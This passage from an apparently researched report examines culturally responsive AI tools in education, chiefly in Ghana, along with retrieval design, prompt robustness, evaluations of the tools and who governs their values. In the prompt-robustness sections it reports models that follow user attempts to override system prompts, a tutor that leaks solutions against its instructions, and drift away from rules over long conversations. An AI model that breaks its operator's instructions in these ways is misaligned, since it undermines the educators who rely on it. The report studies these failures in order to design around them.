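The contents of the store probably explain part of the difference. *CORAL* (2026) points out that rewording a search cannot help when local evidence is missing or when globally dominant sources crowd it out. For the Hakka community in Taiwan, *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Processing in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that selected sources, including some written by the community, markedly improved factual precision and cultural fidelity. A ministry that only switched on web search would be unlikely to get the same benefit for Dagbani speakers, who have written far less of the web.

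### Keeping a search within the syllabus

A passage can be accurate and local but still unsuitable for the class. For instance, *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026) reports that students preparing for China's entrance examinations rejected mathematically correct AI solutions that used methods from outside the syllabus.

In *CHSR-RRF*, Ateya, Ndum and colleagues (2026) measured this problem with material for Cameroon's General Certificate of Education. They divided more than 2,000 past papers, syllabuses, textbooks and other documents into 74,018 passages, each labelled with properties such as subject, level and topic. They wrote 126 test questions and used 61 of them to compare several kinds of search.

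With an ordinary combined search, 76% of the retrieved passages came from the wrong part of the curriculum. For example, a pupil at Ordinary Level might ask about momentum and get an Advanced Level passage on relativity. When code removed passages with the wrong labels before the search, that share fell to 17%, and the search found as many relevant passages as before.

This filter's timing relative to the search was crucial. If a search returns eight passages and 76% are out of scope, filtering afterwards leaves about two, and those two may not answer the question. In the pilot, filtering after the search left no relevant passages. Telling the model to stay on the syllabus would not fix this, because the search has already returned the wrong material by then.

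Even the better method rarely met a strict standard, returning at least one passage that matched every expected label in only 3 of the 61 cases. The researchers examined 36 cases from the weakest categories and attributed 21 to missing data, 10 to faulty document preparation and only 5 to the search method. Better preparation raised the score on questions with many formulas from 0.05 to 0.22, but questions that depended on missing mark schemes stayed at zero. Ateya and colleagues suggest that others could adapt the test to the West African examination that Ghanaian pupils take.

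A system can also refuse a request when its documents are insufficient. *TeachMateGPT* (2026), a tool that writes assessment questions from Bangla science textbooks, checks whether the retrieved passages cover the request before it writes any questions. The table shows how often it refused and how fully the passages covered the request, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Search | Coverage check | Refusals | Coverage |
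|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword and meaning | Yes | 12.5% | 0.724 |
| Keyword only | Yes | 18.8% | 0.682 |
| Meaning only | Yes | 31.3% | 0.618 |
| Keyword and meaning | No | 0% | 0.649 |

Keyword search beat search by meaning, probably because textbooks repeat the exact terms of the syllabus. The check raised coverage but refused one request in eight. All the refusal rates are multiples of one-sixteenth, so the test may have been small. A teacher who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing, whereas a chatbot without the check would have written the questions anyway.

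*Automated Generation of Curriculum-Aligned Multiple-Choice Questions for Malaysian Secondary Mathematics* (2025) found retrieval more reliable than prompts alone for generating questions in Malay. A prompt without documents produced a valid but generic question asking for the definition of an integer. With the official notes, the system built a question around one of their worked examples.

### When the user asks for something else

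A system prompt is supposed to override the user's messages, but models learn this precedence in training, and no code enforces it. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for writing sales emails whose system prompt instructed it to stay on that subject. A user asked it to email Apple's chief executive for help cancelling a television subscription. GPT-4o declined and offered to help with sales, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B wrote the email.

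Models also break rules even when no user asks them to. Mu and colleagues took the prompt for an adventure game and added between 1 and 20 simple rules, such as printing certain words when something happened. The models did fairly well with a few rules, but their pass rates approached zero as the number rose towards 20, even for models that reason before answering. The real prompts in the study contained about five such rules on average.

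More recent models have the same weakness. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay. By 80 rules, no model produced an essay that followed them all, and changing the format of the prompt made no difference.

Obeying every rule at once is a severe standard, however. If a model follows each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will obey all of 10 rules in 60% of essays and all of 80 in under 2%. Most instructions in a long prompt may therefore still work, but a developer cannot know which will fail, and a missed warning about a taboo matters more than a missing proverb. A developer could reduce the risk by keeping the prompt short and sending only the rules that apply to the topic.

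Models can become much less likely to follow a system prompt when a user's request conflicts with it. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) tested five ways users might try to override a system prompt in models that handle images as well as text. For one small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, a conflicting message could cut compliance roughly in half. The researchers had picked that model for its unusual behaviour, so others may comply more often.

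An AI tutor in a cybersecurity course had instructions to guide students with questions instead of giving them solutions. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) reports that the tutor's last message gave a solution in 14.5% of 379 sampled conversations, or about 55 of them. The rate across all replies was probably lower, since students tend to leave once they have the answer. The prompt worked most of the time, which might be enough for including local examples but not for keeping examination answers secret.

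### How long instructions last

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 11 models followed users' instructions about style and format, such as avoiding pronouns, over 50 turns. When the user gave one instruction at the start, accuracy fell by an average of 26% between the first turn and the last. It fell by no more than 12% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the 11.

The average fall was 38% with three instructions given at the start and 63% with three introduced one at a time. Part of the 63% fall is to be expected, because the model begins with one instruction to follow and ends with three. But these conversations also had the lowest accuracy of all after the third instruction was introduced. This is a point in favour of the single summary in semi-automated prompting.

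Short conversations may carry little risk of drifting from local content. *ComplexIF* (2026) found no effect of length between 4 and 10 user turns, which may be enough for a teacher to plan a lesson. A student who talks to a course agent all term will exceed that range.

Drift may also level off. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that models' departures from their instructions settled at a stable level instead of growing without limit, and that reminders lowered this level. In a simplified version of such a process, drift at the next turn is

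D(t + 1) = a × D(t) + b,

where a is the share of existing drift that remains and b is the new drift. If a is 0.8 and b is 2, drift settles at b/(1 − a), or 10. A reminder that halves b also halves the final level, to 5.

Resending the system prompt with every request may not keep its influence from fading, because the prompt stays at the top while the conversation below it grows. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models a system prompt describing a student with ADHD. Each model then played that student in a 28-turn chat about the school day. Four models rated how strongly the symptoms showed on a scale from 0 to 54. The researchers also tried adding text during the conversation.

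| Text added during the conversation | First score | Last score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | None |
| Short reminder, three times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Full description, three times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Specific corrections, when needed | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

For the specific corrections, another model read the latest ratings and wrote advice on any symptoms that had faded or become too strong. This worked best, although the comparison favoured it because the corrections used the same questionnaire as the final scores. Nothing stopped the decline completely. A rule about using Ghanaian names may be easier to maintain than a personality, but the result shows that a system prompt can lose most of its effect in fewer than 30 turns, even with recent models.

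*CulSTAR* (Zheng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether a system's replies respect cultural information from earlier in a conversation whenever it is relevant. Simulated users from ten parts of East and Southeast Asia revealed norms, taboos and personal circumstances over as many as 20 turns. For example, a user might mention early on that the family is in mourning and later ask for help with a celebration.

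Three small models respected the constraints between 50% and 67% of the time, depending on the model and language. Only 14% to 31% of the constraints went five relevant turns without a violation. If failures were random, a model that respected constraints 67% of the time would keep only 0.67⁵, or about 13%, of them through five turns. Qwen3, which had that rate in English, kept 31%. Some constraints were therefore followed fairly reliably, while others were violated repeatedly. Direct contradictions accounted for less than half of the failures. More often, a model let a norm weaken or replaced it with another.

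SEA-LION, the regional model, did no better than Qwen3. Keeping a written record helped more. Zheng and colleagues had Llama 3.1 keep a separate record of confirmed facts, uncertain guesses and current constraints, and update it at every turn. After brief training in how to use the record, the model kept 50% of constraints through five turns in English, up from 22%, and 38% in local languages, up from 14%. The complete system, which added further training, took nearly twice as long to run.

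Users supplied all the cultural content in this test, but the tool lost much of it until the developers added a place to store it. Teachers who prefer to supply values in conversation therefore also depend on how the tool is built, at least in long conversations.

### How the task changes a model's values

A standing instruction can also change values it does not mention. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to choose between pairs of countries on questions such as which had a more interesting culture or was more democratic. The models answered with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The 15 countries included Kenya and Nigeria.

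For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task significantly changed the choices in 37% of comparisons. Rewording the prompt did so in 10% and changing the temperature in 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive model, and its choices changed significantly in 55% of comparisons between tasks. Compared with their average, all five models favoured richer countries more when they had no context and poorer countries more when writing a video script.

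Auditing a model's values without a developer's instructions may give a misleading picture of the same model inside a lesson planner, because a developer who writes only "produce a school essay" might shift the model's preferences without meaning to.

The shifts were limited. When the researchers had the models rank 50 outcomes, such as averting deaths or receiving money, the overall order stayed almost the same across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96. Most of the changes were among similar outcomes. Didenko and colleagues likewise found that models' rankings on cultural values are steadier than their scores.

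### Customised assistants and newer general models

*Glocalizing Generative AI in Education for the Global South* cites 2024 comparisons in which Kwon's customised mathematics chatbot beat ordinary ChatGPT, but customised GPTs lost to the newer GPT-4o on a medical examination. More recent results suggest that the choice of model still matters a great deal for cultural facts. In Chen and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly, GPT-5.5 55.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.9%. A school that kept an old model, however carefully customised, could miss gains of this size.

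An upgrade can reduce the number of correct answers, though. Claude Opus 4.7 got 39.5% right, down from 48.1% for Opus 4.6, because it declined to answer far more often, but its wrong answers also fell, from 34.1% to 21.7%. A teacher posted to an unfamiliar district, who cannot spot a false claim about local customs, might well be better off with the newer model.

Customisation looks stronger when a system has to keep track of context. Llama 3.1 with Zheng and colleagues' full system met cultural constraints 75% of the time in English, compared with 67% for the newer Qwen3 without it. Both are small models, and a leading commercial model might beat either. No published test seems to give a customised classroom assistant and a leading 2026 model the same syllabus and compare their answers.

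Such a test would have to separate the documents from the rest of the customisation. No general model can learn a college's unpublished lecture notes from the web, so a tool that contains them has a lasting advantage on questions about that course. But a teacher could remove much of that advantage by attaching the same notes to a newer chatbot.

### What code can guarantee

Some developers respond to the weakness of prompts by moving important rules into code. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes a tutor that does this for two university programming courses in the United States. An ordinary program sets the maximum help each student may receive, on an eight-step scale from encouragement to a full solution. It uses the student's record of progress but not the student's message, so pleading cannot raise the limit. Another program removes solution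 code from the replies, and a second model checks the risky ones.

The tutor met all four of Pisan's targets in automated tests with scripted students. But the program that removes code can miss a solution that the model splits between blocks, explains in plain prose or writes in another programming language. The limit itself is certain, but whether the tutor stays within it still depends partly on a model's judgement.

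Cultural fit is harder to check for than program code, which can be recognized by signs such as braces and semicolons. No such marks distinguish a culturally suitable example from an unsuitable one. A developer can still enforce many of the conditions around a reply.

| Aim | What code can guarantee | What it can only make more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping to the syllabus | The search covers only documents labelled for the right grade and subject | The search finds a useful passage and the model interprets it correctly |
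| Accurate local terms | The program flags words that are missing from an approved glossary | The model uses the right word in the right sense |
| Local examples | Every request includes the teacher's district and confirmed summary | The example suits the pupils |
| Respectful tone and sound advice | Every request includes the relevant instructions | The model follows them, especially late in a conversation |
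| Control of access | Only people with permission can open a course or change its settings | Those people choose good settings |
| Oversight | The log records each exchange, its sources and the model that answered | A reviewer notices a stereotype or a mistranslation |

The guarantees also depend on people preparing the data correctly. If someone files a senior high school passage under Basic 5, the program will treat it as valid for every Basic 5 class until somebody corrects the label.

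## What the tools have done for lessons, teachers and students

A tool can search the right syllabus and follow its instructions but still produce a lesson that no teacher wants. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to examine the lessons, the teachers who use them and what the pupils learn. Most educational studies of culturally responsive AI assess written lesson plans, and a few follow teachers who use a tool at work.

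### Comparisons with a general chatbot

The most striking result is the Culturally Responsive Lesson Planner's count of 48.5 cultural elements, against 21 for GPT-4o, but it seems to rest on very little material. According to Nyaaba and colleagues, Nyaaba and Zhai's 2025 test of the planner covered one Grade 7 science lesson for the Ashanti Region, with limited expert review. The planner did better than ordinary GPT on cultural relevance, factual accuracy and fit with the curriculum. One lesson shows that the planner can produce more local content, but not how often it does so or whether it works as well in history or mathematics. A simple count also favours longer lessons, which have room for more references.

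The test of the 2024 science assessment generator was equally small, since its questions on predators and prey for Ghana, the United States and China all came from one American science standard. The designers themselves compared the generator's results with those of GPT-4o, which received only a plain instruction to generate the items. The generator had its script, and the designers had uploaded their cultural framework and a bank of science items from Stanford University. *Generative AI for Culturally Responsive Science Assessment* acknowledges that outside experts still need to check the results.

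The generator wrote separate questions for each country, with key words in Akan for Ghana and animals such as the wolf and the Amur tiger for the other two. But the designers judged it generously, crediting it both for translating words into Akan and for writing the Ghanaian questions mostly in English, as the country's language policy requires. Under the heading of religion, the generator had Ghanaian pupils reflect on traditional animistic beliefs. The designers counted this as a strength, although most Ghanaians are Christian or Muslim.

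Like the planner, the generator combines built-in and prompted elements, so its results don't show which approach works better. It may have outperformed GPT-4o because of the script, the uploaded documents or the more detailed request. If a teacher had given GPT-4o the same facts in one message, the comparison would have shown how much the script added.

### Four experts and the lessons they made

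Nyaaba and nine colleagues followed up the planner's first test in November 2025 with the study comparing its lessons with official NaCCA plans. Four specialists took part, apparently one for each subject. All had more than five years' experience in their field, had worked in teacher education and were familiar with local languages and school customs.

Each specialist paired an official plan with a lesson the planner generated on the same topic. The mathematics lesson covered word problems and the science lesson covered natural cycles, both for Basic 4. The creative arts and computing lessons were for junior high school. The specialists then scored the generated lessons on 25 items in five groups and wrote comments comparing them with the official plans.

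| Group of items | Computing | Science | Creative arts | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher agency | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Contextual relevance | 3.6 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Bias awareness | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.05 |
| Linguistic responsiveness | 3.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.05 |
| Cultural representation | 2.4 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 2.25 |

Although the published scale ends at 3 ("Strongly Evident"), 39 of the 100 individual scores are 4s. A conference abstract of the same study, *Human Experts' Evaluation of Generative AI's Potential to Contextualize STEAM Education*, describes a five-point scale and gives teacher agency an average of 4.60, one point above the 3.6 in the paper. The specialists may therefore have scored from 1 to 5, and the researchers may later have renumbered the scale from 0 to 4. That would not explain the abstract's next-highest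 average, 4.53, which has no counterpart in the paper.

The lowest score, an average of 2.25 for cultural representation, is 75% of the maximum on a scale that ends at 3 but only 56% on one that ends at 4.

Among individual items, the planner scored lowest on challenging the idea of a single culture, which averaged 1.75 and received a 0 in mathematics. Affirming diverse identities and sensitivity to historical injustice were next, both averaging 2.0. These three items come closest to the social criticism that Ladson-Billings wanted from culturally relevant teaching. The planner did best at fitting the curriculum and leaving teachers free to adapt the lesson.

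Comparisons between subjects are less reliable. If a single specialist scored each lesson, the gap between creative arts and mathematics could exist because one marker was more lenient than the other. The art specialist gave full marks on all ten items for contextual relevance and teacher agency.

The specialists had prompted the planner for local themes, languages and community symbols, so a high score for contextual relevance partly shows that the planner followed their requests. The study did not include lessons that an ordinary chatbot produced from a plain prompt, or lessons that ordinary teachers produced with the planner.

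Ordinary teachers might get less from it. Nyaaba and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Ngman-Wara that found Ghana's junior high school science teachers had limited knowledge of how to teach science in a local context. This supports the case for building local values into the system, which assumes that many teachers cannot supply the local knowledge a general model lacks.

### Information security in two versions

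The two computing lessons are an example of what the specialists compared. Both teach pupils in Basic 7, the first year of junior high school, that information should be confidential, accurate and available when needed.

In the official version, the teacher reviews the previous lesson, then has the class discuss what information security means and research its principles in pairs. The notes define confidentiality partly by who needs information for their "organizational functions", which is a sound definition for an office but has little to do with a twelve-year-old's life.

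The planner's version opens with mobile money, the phone payment service Ghanaians call MoMo. The teacher asks whether pupils have ever seen someone tell another person a PIN. The pupils then imagine a friend picking up their phone and reading the family's health records. The lesson uses an unaltered report card to illustrate accuracy, and hospital records that a doctor can find to illustrate availability. Finally, groups act out short cases. In one, the school attendance file is locked in the head teacher's drawer, and the pupils have to say which principle this breaks.

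The examples help explain the concepts. A pupil who understands why nobody should share a mobile money (MoMo) PIN has understood confidentiality, whereas a lesson that only mentioned a Ghanaian name or festival could leave the idea as abstract as before.

The Dagbani is more doubtful. One question asks pupils whether they know what "confidentiali" means, which is the English word "confidential" with an "i" added. Teachers who mix languages often keep technical terms in English, but the lesson also supplies Dagbani phrases for the definitions, and a pupil could learn the wrong idea from a bad translation. This is a real risk, given the specialist's complaint about inaccurate translations.

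The scoring gave more credit for including Dagbani than for using it well. The computing lesson scored only 2 for syntax but 4 for cultural idioms and 4 for translation and multilingual support. A school that saw only the lesson's average language score of 3.4 might let a teacher read the phrases aloud without asking a fluent speaker to check them.

### What the official plans lacked

The comparison with official plans matters more to the dispute than the scores do. The specialists found the NaCCA plans generic even though they came from the national curriculum, so a country that builds its curriculum into an AI system still has to add its culture some other way.

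This evidence consists of comments, because the paper gives no rubric scores for the official plans. The comparison also favoured the planner, since each generated lesson had to work in only one district, while NaCCA's plans have to work in all of them. A specialist who spent the same time adapting an official plan by hand might have produced something just as local. Comparing the generated lessons with that version would show how much of their cultural content came from the specialist.

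The planner's local content could also be thin, as its science lesson suggests. The lesson starts well, with pupils listing recurring events such as harvest festivals. The teacher then demonstrates evaporation and condensation with a bowl of water, a source of heat and a cool surface, and adds that rain matters for maize and yams. The demonstration would be the same anywhere. The science specialist scored the lesson 2 for reflecting local realities and 1 for including several cultural examples.

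According to the conference abstract, the generated lessons covered national priorities less well than the official plans did and gave too little attention to global competencies, the skills pupils need beyond their own country. Priorities like these apply to every school, so a ministry can write them into a system once. The specialists' prompts were better at supplying what differed between districts.

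### Pilots and launches in Ghana

The customised GPT for Ghanaian student teachers, called 21st Century Teacher Educator, has had a public launch but no published trial. About 250 students and several staff attended the launch at Bagabaga College of Education in March 2025, where a co-founder of the group promoting the tool demonstrated it. *Glocalizing Generative AI in Education for the Global South* reports that staff and students praised its fit with local conditions and wanted other colleges to have it. This is useful evidence of demand, but people at a launch have had little time to find a tool's faults.

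The tool's sample output stereotypes children from farming communities, which is a more serious fault than a misspelt word. A lecture note on differences between learners describes a child from a farming community who "may struggle with reading but excel in hands-on activities". The tool then turned this example into a multiple-choice question in which student teachers had to choose what a child from a farming background is good at, with options including essay writing, silent reading and hands-on activities.

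The example is local, since many Ghanaian children grow up on farms, but it is also a stereotype that could lower a teacher's expectations of half her class. The feedback the paper describes does not mention this problem.

The same note divides pupils into visual, auditory, reading and hands-on learners. Psychologists have found little evidence that teaching to such "learning styles" helps. The idea may have come from the model's training or from the colleges' own course materials, which the developers had loaded into the tool. If it came from the course materials, retrieval worked as intended, but a tool that follows a local curriculum closely also repeats that curriculum's mistakes.

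Ghana piloted its apps for senior high schools, built on PlayLab, with 71 teachers. Ghana News Agency reports that 95% of them found lesson planning significantly faster and that 93% planned to keep using the apps outside their professional learning sessions. The teachers covered more than 30 subjects, with only two or three teachers for each, so few people were likely to notice a fault in the chemistry app, for example. The time saving is easier to believe because teachers know how long they usually spend on planning, though a lesson plan made quickly may still need local examples.

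### Shiksha Copilot in Karnataka

*Shiksha Copilot* (Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger field study, in which 1,043 teachers in 757 government schools in the Indian state of Karnataka used a lesson-planning tool. The schools taught in Kannada, and some also had English-medium classes. Most of the schools had few teaching materials and little digital equipment.

The tool draws on several layers of an AI system and adds people to check the results:

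1. GPT-4o drafts the learning objectives for a topic, and a curator, who has a degree in the subject, corrects them.
2. The model writes an English lesson from the corrected objectives and passages retrieved from the state's textbooks. Standing prompts tell it to suit schools with few resources. A curator reviews each part.
3. A smaller Indian model, which the developers fine-tuned for educational translation, puts the lesson into Kannada. Another curator edits the language.
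4. Teachers make their own copies of the finished plan and adapt them to their classes.

The curators judged 96% of 7,744 parts of the English lessons suitable for classroom use without changes, and another 3.5% needed small adjustments. They had already done much of the difficult work in the first step, when they corrected the objectives the model had written for the state syllabus. For a lesson on the reflection of light, the model's objectives covered only basic definitions and left out mirror types and how images form. Once a curator had corrected the objectives, the lesson usually needed little editing. One curator thought an expert teacher was essential for the objectives but that an ordinary teacher could catch the remaining faults.

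This division of work gives some support to the case for building local values into the system. A scarce expert corrects the objectives once, and every teacher who opens the plan benefits. A teacher who did not realise that mirror types were missing would not know to ask for them, however skilled at prompting.

Kannada was harder, and the translations needed extensive editing even though the developers had fine-tuned a translation model, partly on matching sentences from English and Kannada textbooks. Dennison and colleagues analysed 965 curated plans in English and only 26 in Kannada. Teachers made 4,064 copies from the English plans and 1,480 from the Kannada ones. If the analysed plans were the only ones available, teachers copied each English plan about four times on average and each Kannada plan about 57 times. Teachers who found nothing in Kannada used the English plans instead, which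 they could read but their pupils often could not.

The project also shows that a widely used tool may involve little prompting. Only 146 of the teachers could ask the AI to rewrite a lesson or answer questions about it, and the project chose them largely for their active use of the platform. The other 897, or 86%, could edit plans by hand and generate question papers. Most of the teachers therefore drew local content from a curated default and their own knowledge, without conversing with the AI. Cost was one reason for the restriction, since philanthropic grants paid for the AI.

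After three months, teachers spent less time planning, reported less stress and moved towards lessons with more activities. These results come from surveys taken before and after teachers started using the tool, without a comparison group, so other changes during the school year may have contributed. Only 406 teachers, or 39%, completed both surveys. Teachers with full access to the AI made up 14% of users but 24% of those respondents, which suggests that enthusiasts were more likely to reply.

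Some of the time teachers saved was on paperwork that had nothing to do with pupils. Karnataka requires teachers to keep written lesson plans in a five-stage format, and the tool produced plans in that format. A teacher could print one for an inspector and teach something else. This still helped teachers who had too much paperwork, and Dennison and colleagues report that many also used the plans in class. But time saved is a poor measure of cultural fit, because a generic plan would satisfy an inspector just as quickly.

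The teachers also received three hours of training, after which four mentors each supported about 250 of them through WhatsApp, phone calls and school visits. Dennison and colleagues cite a study by Choi and others in Sierra Leone, where an AI chatbot made teachers more confident, but poor infrastructure and a lack of trust kept them from using it for long.

### Teaching teachers to prompt

To supply local values through prompts, teachers have to learn what to include. Ewart (2026), in *From Macro to Culturally Responsive and Sustaining Contextualized Micro-Prompts*, proposes a continuum for trainee teachers, who start with broad "macro-prompts" and work towards "micro-prompts" that contain details of their pupils' context. A macro-prompt might ask for an inclusive lesson on evaporation. A micro-prompt might add that the pupils speak Gurune, that several of their families dry okra for sale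 and that two pupils have just arrived from another region, a detail that no ministry could build into a system.

In *Culturally Responsive STEM Teaching with Artificial Intelligence*, Ko reports that trainee teachers valued AI for saving time and suggesting ideas, but thought its lessons needed customising to be culturally responsive. Adapting lessons is harder than recognising the need to, and trainees will have less time for it in their first job.

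*First-Year Teachers Navigating Generative Artificial Intelligence* followed two new elementary teachers for two years through their lesson plans, journals and interviews. AI helped them brainstorm and adapt work for multilingual pupils, but it continued to fit their local contexts poorly. A study of two people cannot show how common this is, but two years is long enough to learn the basics of prompting, so the problem may not disappear with practice.

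Courses in prompting can also have the cultural bias they are supposed to correct. *Prompt Engineering for Responsible Generative AI Use in African Education* (2026) reports on a three-day training series. Its appendix uses a pie recipe to show how to reword a request, and a question about the genre of the *Odyssey* to show how to change the task. The techniques work with any subject, so a course for African educators could have used a recipe for kenkey and a question about an Ananse story instead.

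The advice in that appendix to try different phrasing or put the examples before the question also concerns only the form of a prompt. Teachers can learn this in an afternoon, but they need to know their pupils and the subject to recognize which facts about a class would change the lesson.

### Evidence on pupils' learning

Neither the Ghanaian evaluations nor the study in Karnataka measured what pupils learned. *Glocalizing Generative AI in Education for the Global South* leaves the effects on academic performance and teaching for future research. Nyaaba and colleagues call for studies of their lessons in real classrooms.

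A better lesson plan may not lead to more learning. The teacher might skip the local activity because the class is too large, or pupils might remember the story about a stolen PIN and forget the principle. Pupils might also find the local example patronising. A teenager in Tamale who wants to work in software, for instance, may prefer a lesson about hacking a bank.

Research on teaching without AI gives some reason for optimism. *Generative AI for Culturally Responsive Science Assessment* cites a review by Jin, which found that Indigenous students in science programmes had better educational outcomes when teachers connected Indigenous knowledge with Western science. It also describes an assessment for Hawaiian-language immersion schools that measured students' abilities better than tests that did not suit their language and culture. But people who knew the communities designed those programmes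 and that assessment. A chatbot that adds okra to a standard lesson changes much less, and its effect may be smaller too.

Even a small effect is measurable if the trial is large enough. Suppose researchers randomly assign some classes to AI lessons with local content and others to lessons from the same model without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 95% level, each group needs about

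n = 15.7 × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ) / d² pupils.

Here d is the difference in average test scores divided by the standard deviation, m is the class size, and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. The term in brackets is needed because pupils in one class share a teacher, so 40 of them provide less information than 40 pupils from different schools.

With an effect size (d) of 0.2, classes of 40 pupils (m) and an intraclass correlation (ρ) of 0.2, a trial needs about 3,450 pupils, or 87 classes, in each group. Testing pupils before the lessons could reduce this number considerably, because researchers could then allow for what pupils already knew. Without such a test, Ghana's pilot with 71 teachers would have been too small. The project in Karnataka, with 757 schools, was large enough for a trial of this size.

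The choice of test would affect the result. Pupils who had learned about confidentiality through mobile money would have an advantage on a question about mobile money, and the other group might do better on one about office records. A fair test would include both, along with examples neither group had seen. Even this test would miss part of what culturally responsive teaching is for. To find out whether pupils had become more confident using Dagbani, or more willing to question what they were told, researchers would have to listen to them in class.

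## Who decides which local values are built in

Somebody a pupil has never met chose her AI tutor's tone, examples and advice, so a pupil who learns to question what she is told might start with the tutor. Those choices matter more the more consistently the tutor follows them. The assistant that described a Ghanaian farm child as a struggling reader would do more harm if it gave the same example in every lecture note. Consistency helps only if the values are right, and people in one country, or even one classroom, can disagree about which values those are.

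### The case for a public body

NaCCA, Ghana's curriculum agency, has a better claim than a foreign company to decide what the country's schools teach. It publishes its curriculum, so parents can read it and object. The education minister has to answer questions about it in Parliament, and voters can replace the government, but they have no comparable power over OpenAI.

A public body can also protect pupils against pressure from their own families and communities. For example, NaCCA's commitment to gender equity gives some support to a girl in a district where most families expect daughters to leave school early.

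However, elections are an imprecise way to hold anyone accountable for an AI tutor's advice. Voters choose governments mainly over prices, jobs and security, and most would never learn that a system prompt had changed. A developer can rewrite a prompt in minutes, and far more quietly than a ministry could change a printed syllabus. The accountability argument therefore depends on the public body publishing its AI tools' instructions, with a record of changes, as it does the curriculum.

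### One country, many customs

Suppose a pupil in Ghana asks an AI tutor who inherits a house that a father built. By Akan custom, which is strongest in the south, a man's property goes to his mother's side of the family, such as his brothers or his sister's sons. The Dagomba in the north trace descent through the father. Under national law since 1985, when someone dies without a will, most of their property goes to the surviving spouse and children. A tutor with "Ghanaian values" could give any of these answers, and many Ghanaians would feel it had left out their own.

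The choice of language causes a similar problem. A Dagbani-speaking class in Tamale that used an AI tutor in Twi would replace an American default with a southern Ghanaian one.

Official accounts also go out of date. A list of Ghanaian customs from 2005 would have left out mobile money, which the lesson planner later used to teach information security. Mwesigwa argues that people make culture as they deal with one another. If so, every stored version needs revising, and somebody has to decide when to revise it.

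Ghana's president launched a national AI strategy for 2025–2035 in April 2026. According to *Education-centered critical policy analysis of AI*, the strategy leaves teachers' agency and public participation underdeveloped. Its list of key public bodies includes the Bank of Ghana and the tax authority. Teachers, pupils and parents appear mainly as people to train or help, and the strategy aims to train a million young people in AI by 2033.

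The strategy proposes funding the collection and labelling of text and speech in Ghanaian languages, but it does not explain how teachers would use those languages with AI in class. Dagbani speakers could therefore supply data without having a say in how an AI tutor uses it. An online consultation would not be enough to correct this, because 4G coverage is only 41% in rural areas, compared with 88% in towns.

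Gaps in the strategy do not prove that officials failed to consult teachers. Nyaaba and colleagues acknowledge that they had no access to unpublished consultation reports and that later plans may fill some of the gaps. They also have a stake in the outcome, since their analysis recommends locally designed tools and gives Nyaaba's own GenAITEd Ghana as an example. Still, the passages they quote support their main complaint.

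They want Ghana to work with teachers, parents, rural communities, disability advocates and speakers of different languages to write a separate framework for AI in education. They cite Sherry Arnstein, who in 1969 distinguished participation that influences a decision from consultation for show. But they do not propose a rule for settling disagreements among these groups, so the class in Tamale still would not know whose account of inheritance its tutor would give.

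### Values required by the state

China's government requires particular values by law. The Cyberspace Administration of China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. Six other national bodies, including the education and public security ministries, approved them. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, and exempt companies, universities and others that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

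Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes democracy, freedom, equality, patriotism, honesty and friendliness. Few teachers anywhere would object to a tutor that encouraged honesty and friendliness. The article's political force comes from its prohibitions on content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the national image or undermines national unity. The prohibitions also cover terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, which many other countries restrict too.

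A national standard in force since November 2025 turns these duties into procedures. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, shows how many layers of a system they reach:

- Before collecting training data from a source, developers check a random sample. They must reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".
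- They filter all the remaining data, and may fine-tune the model on examples of safe replies.
- They keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week. It needs at least 200 for each of eight risks listed under the core values.
- They test the model with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. At least 90% of the sampled replies must be free of all of them.
- They monitor what users type, and suspend service to people who repeatedly enter prohibited material.

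China's rules require local values to be built in at almost every layer, from the training data to the software around the model. The rules are less strict than they sound, because they allow one in ten sampled replies to fail. CSET adds that the authorities may struggle to enforce the more demanding requirements, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

The standard also discourages needless refusals. Developers must keep at least 500 questions that a model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, beliefs, customs and history. A pupil can therefore get an answer about the political system, but it must still avoid the prohibited content.

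China was still registering new generative AI services under its 2023 measures in 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records 72 new services and 49 new applications for March and April. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that separate rules for human-like AI services took effect in July, and that China's planning agency wanted faster work on a national AI law.

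### Telling responsiveness from control

NaCCA and the Cyberspace Administration are both public bodies that decide what schools or AI services may present as right, so the fact that a public body chose the values is not enough to distinguish cultural responsiveness from ideological control. Four possible tests are consent, exit, basic rights and contestability. A rule is contestable if the people it affects can find out about it, criticise it and have a realistic chance of changing it.

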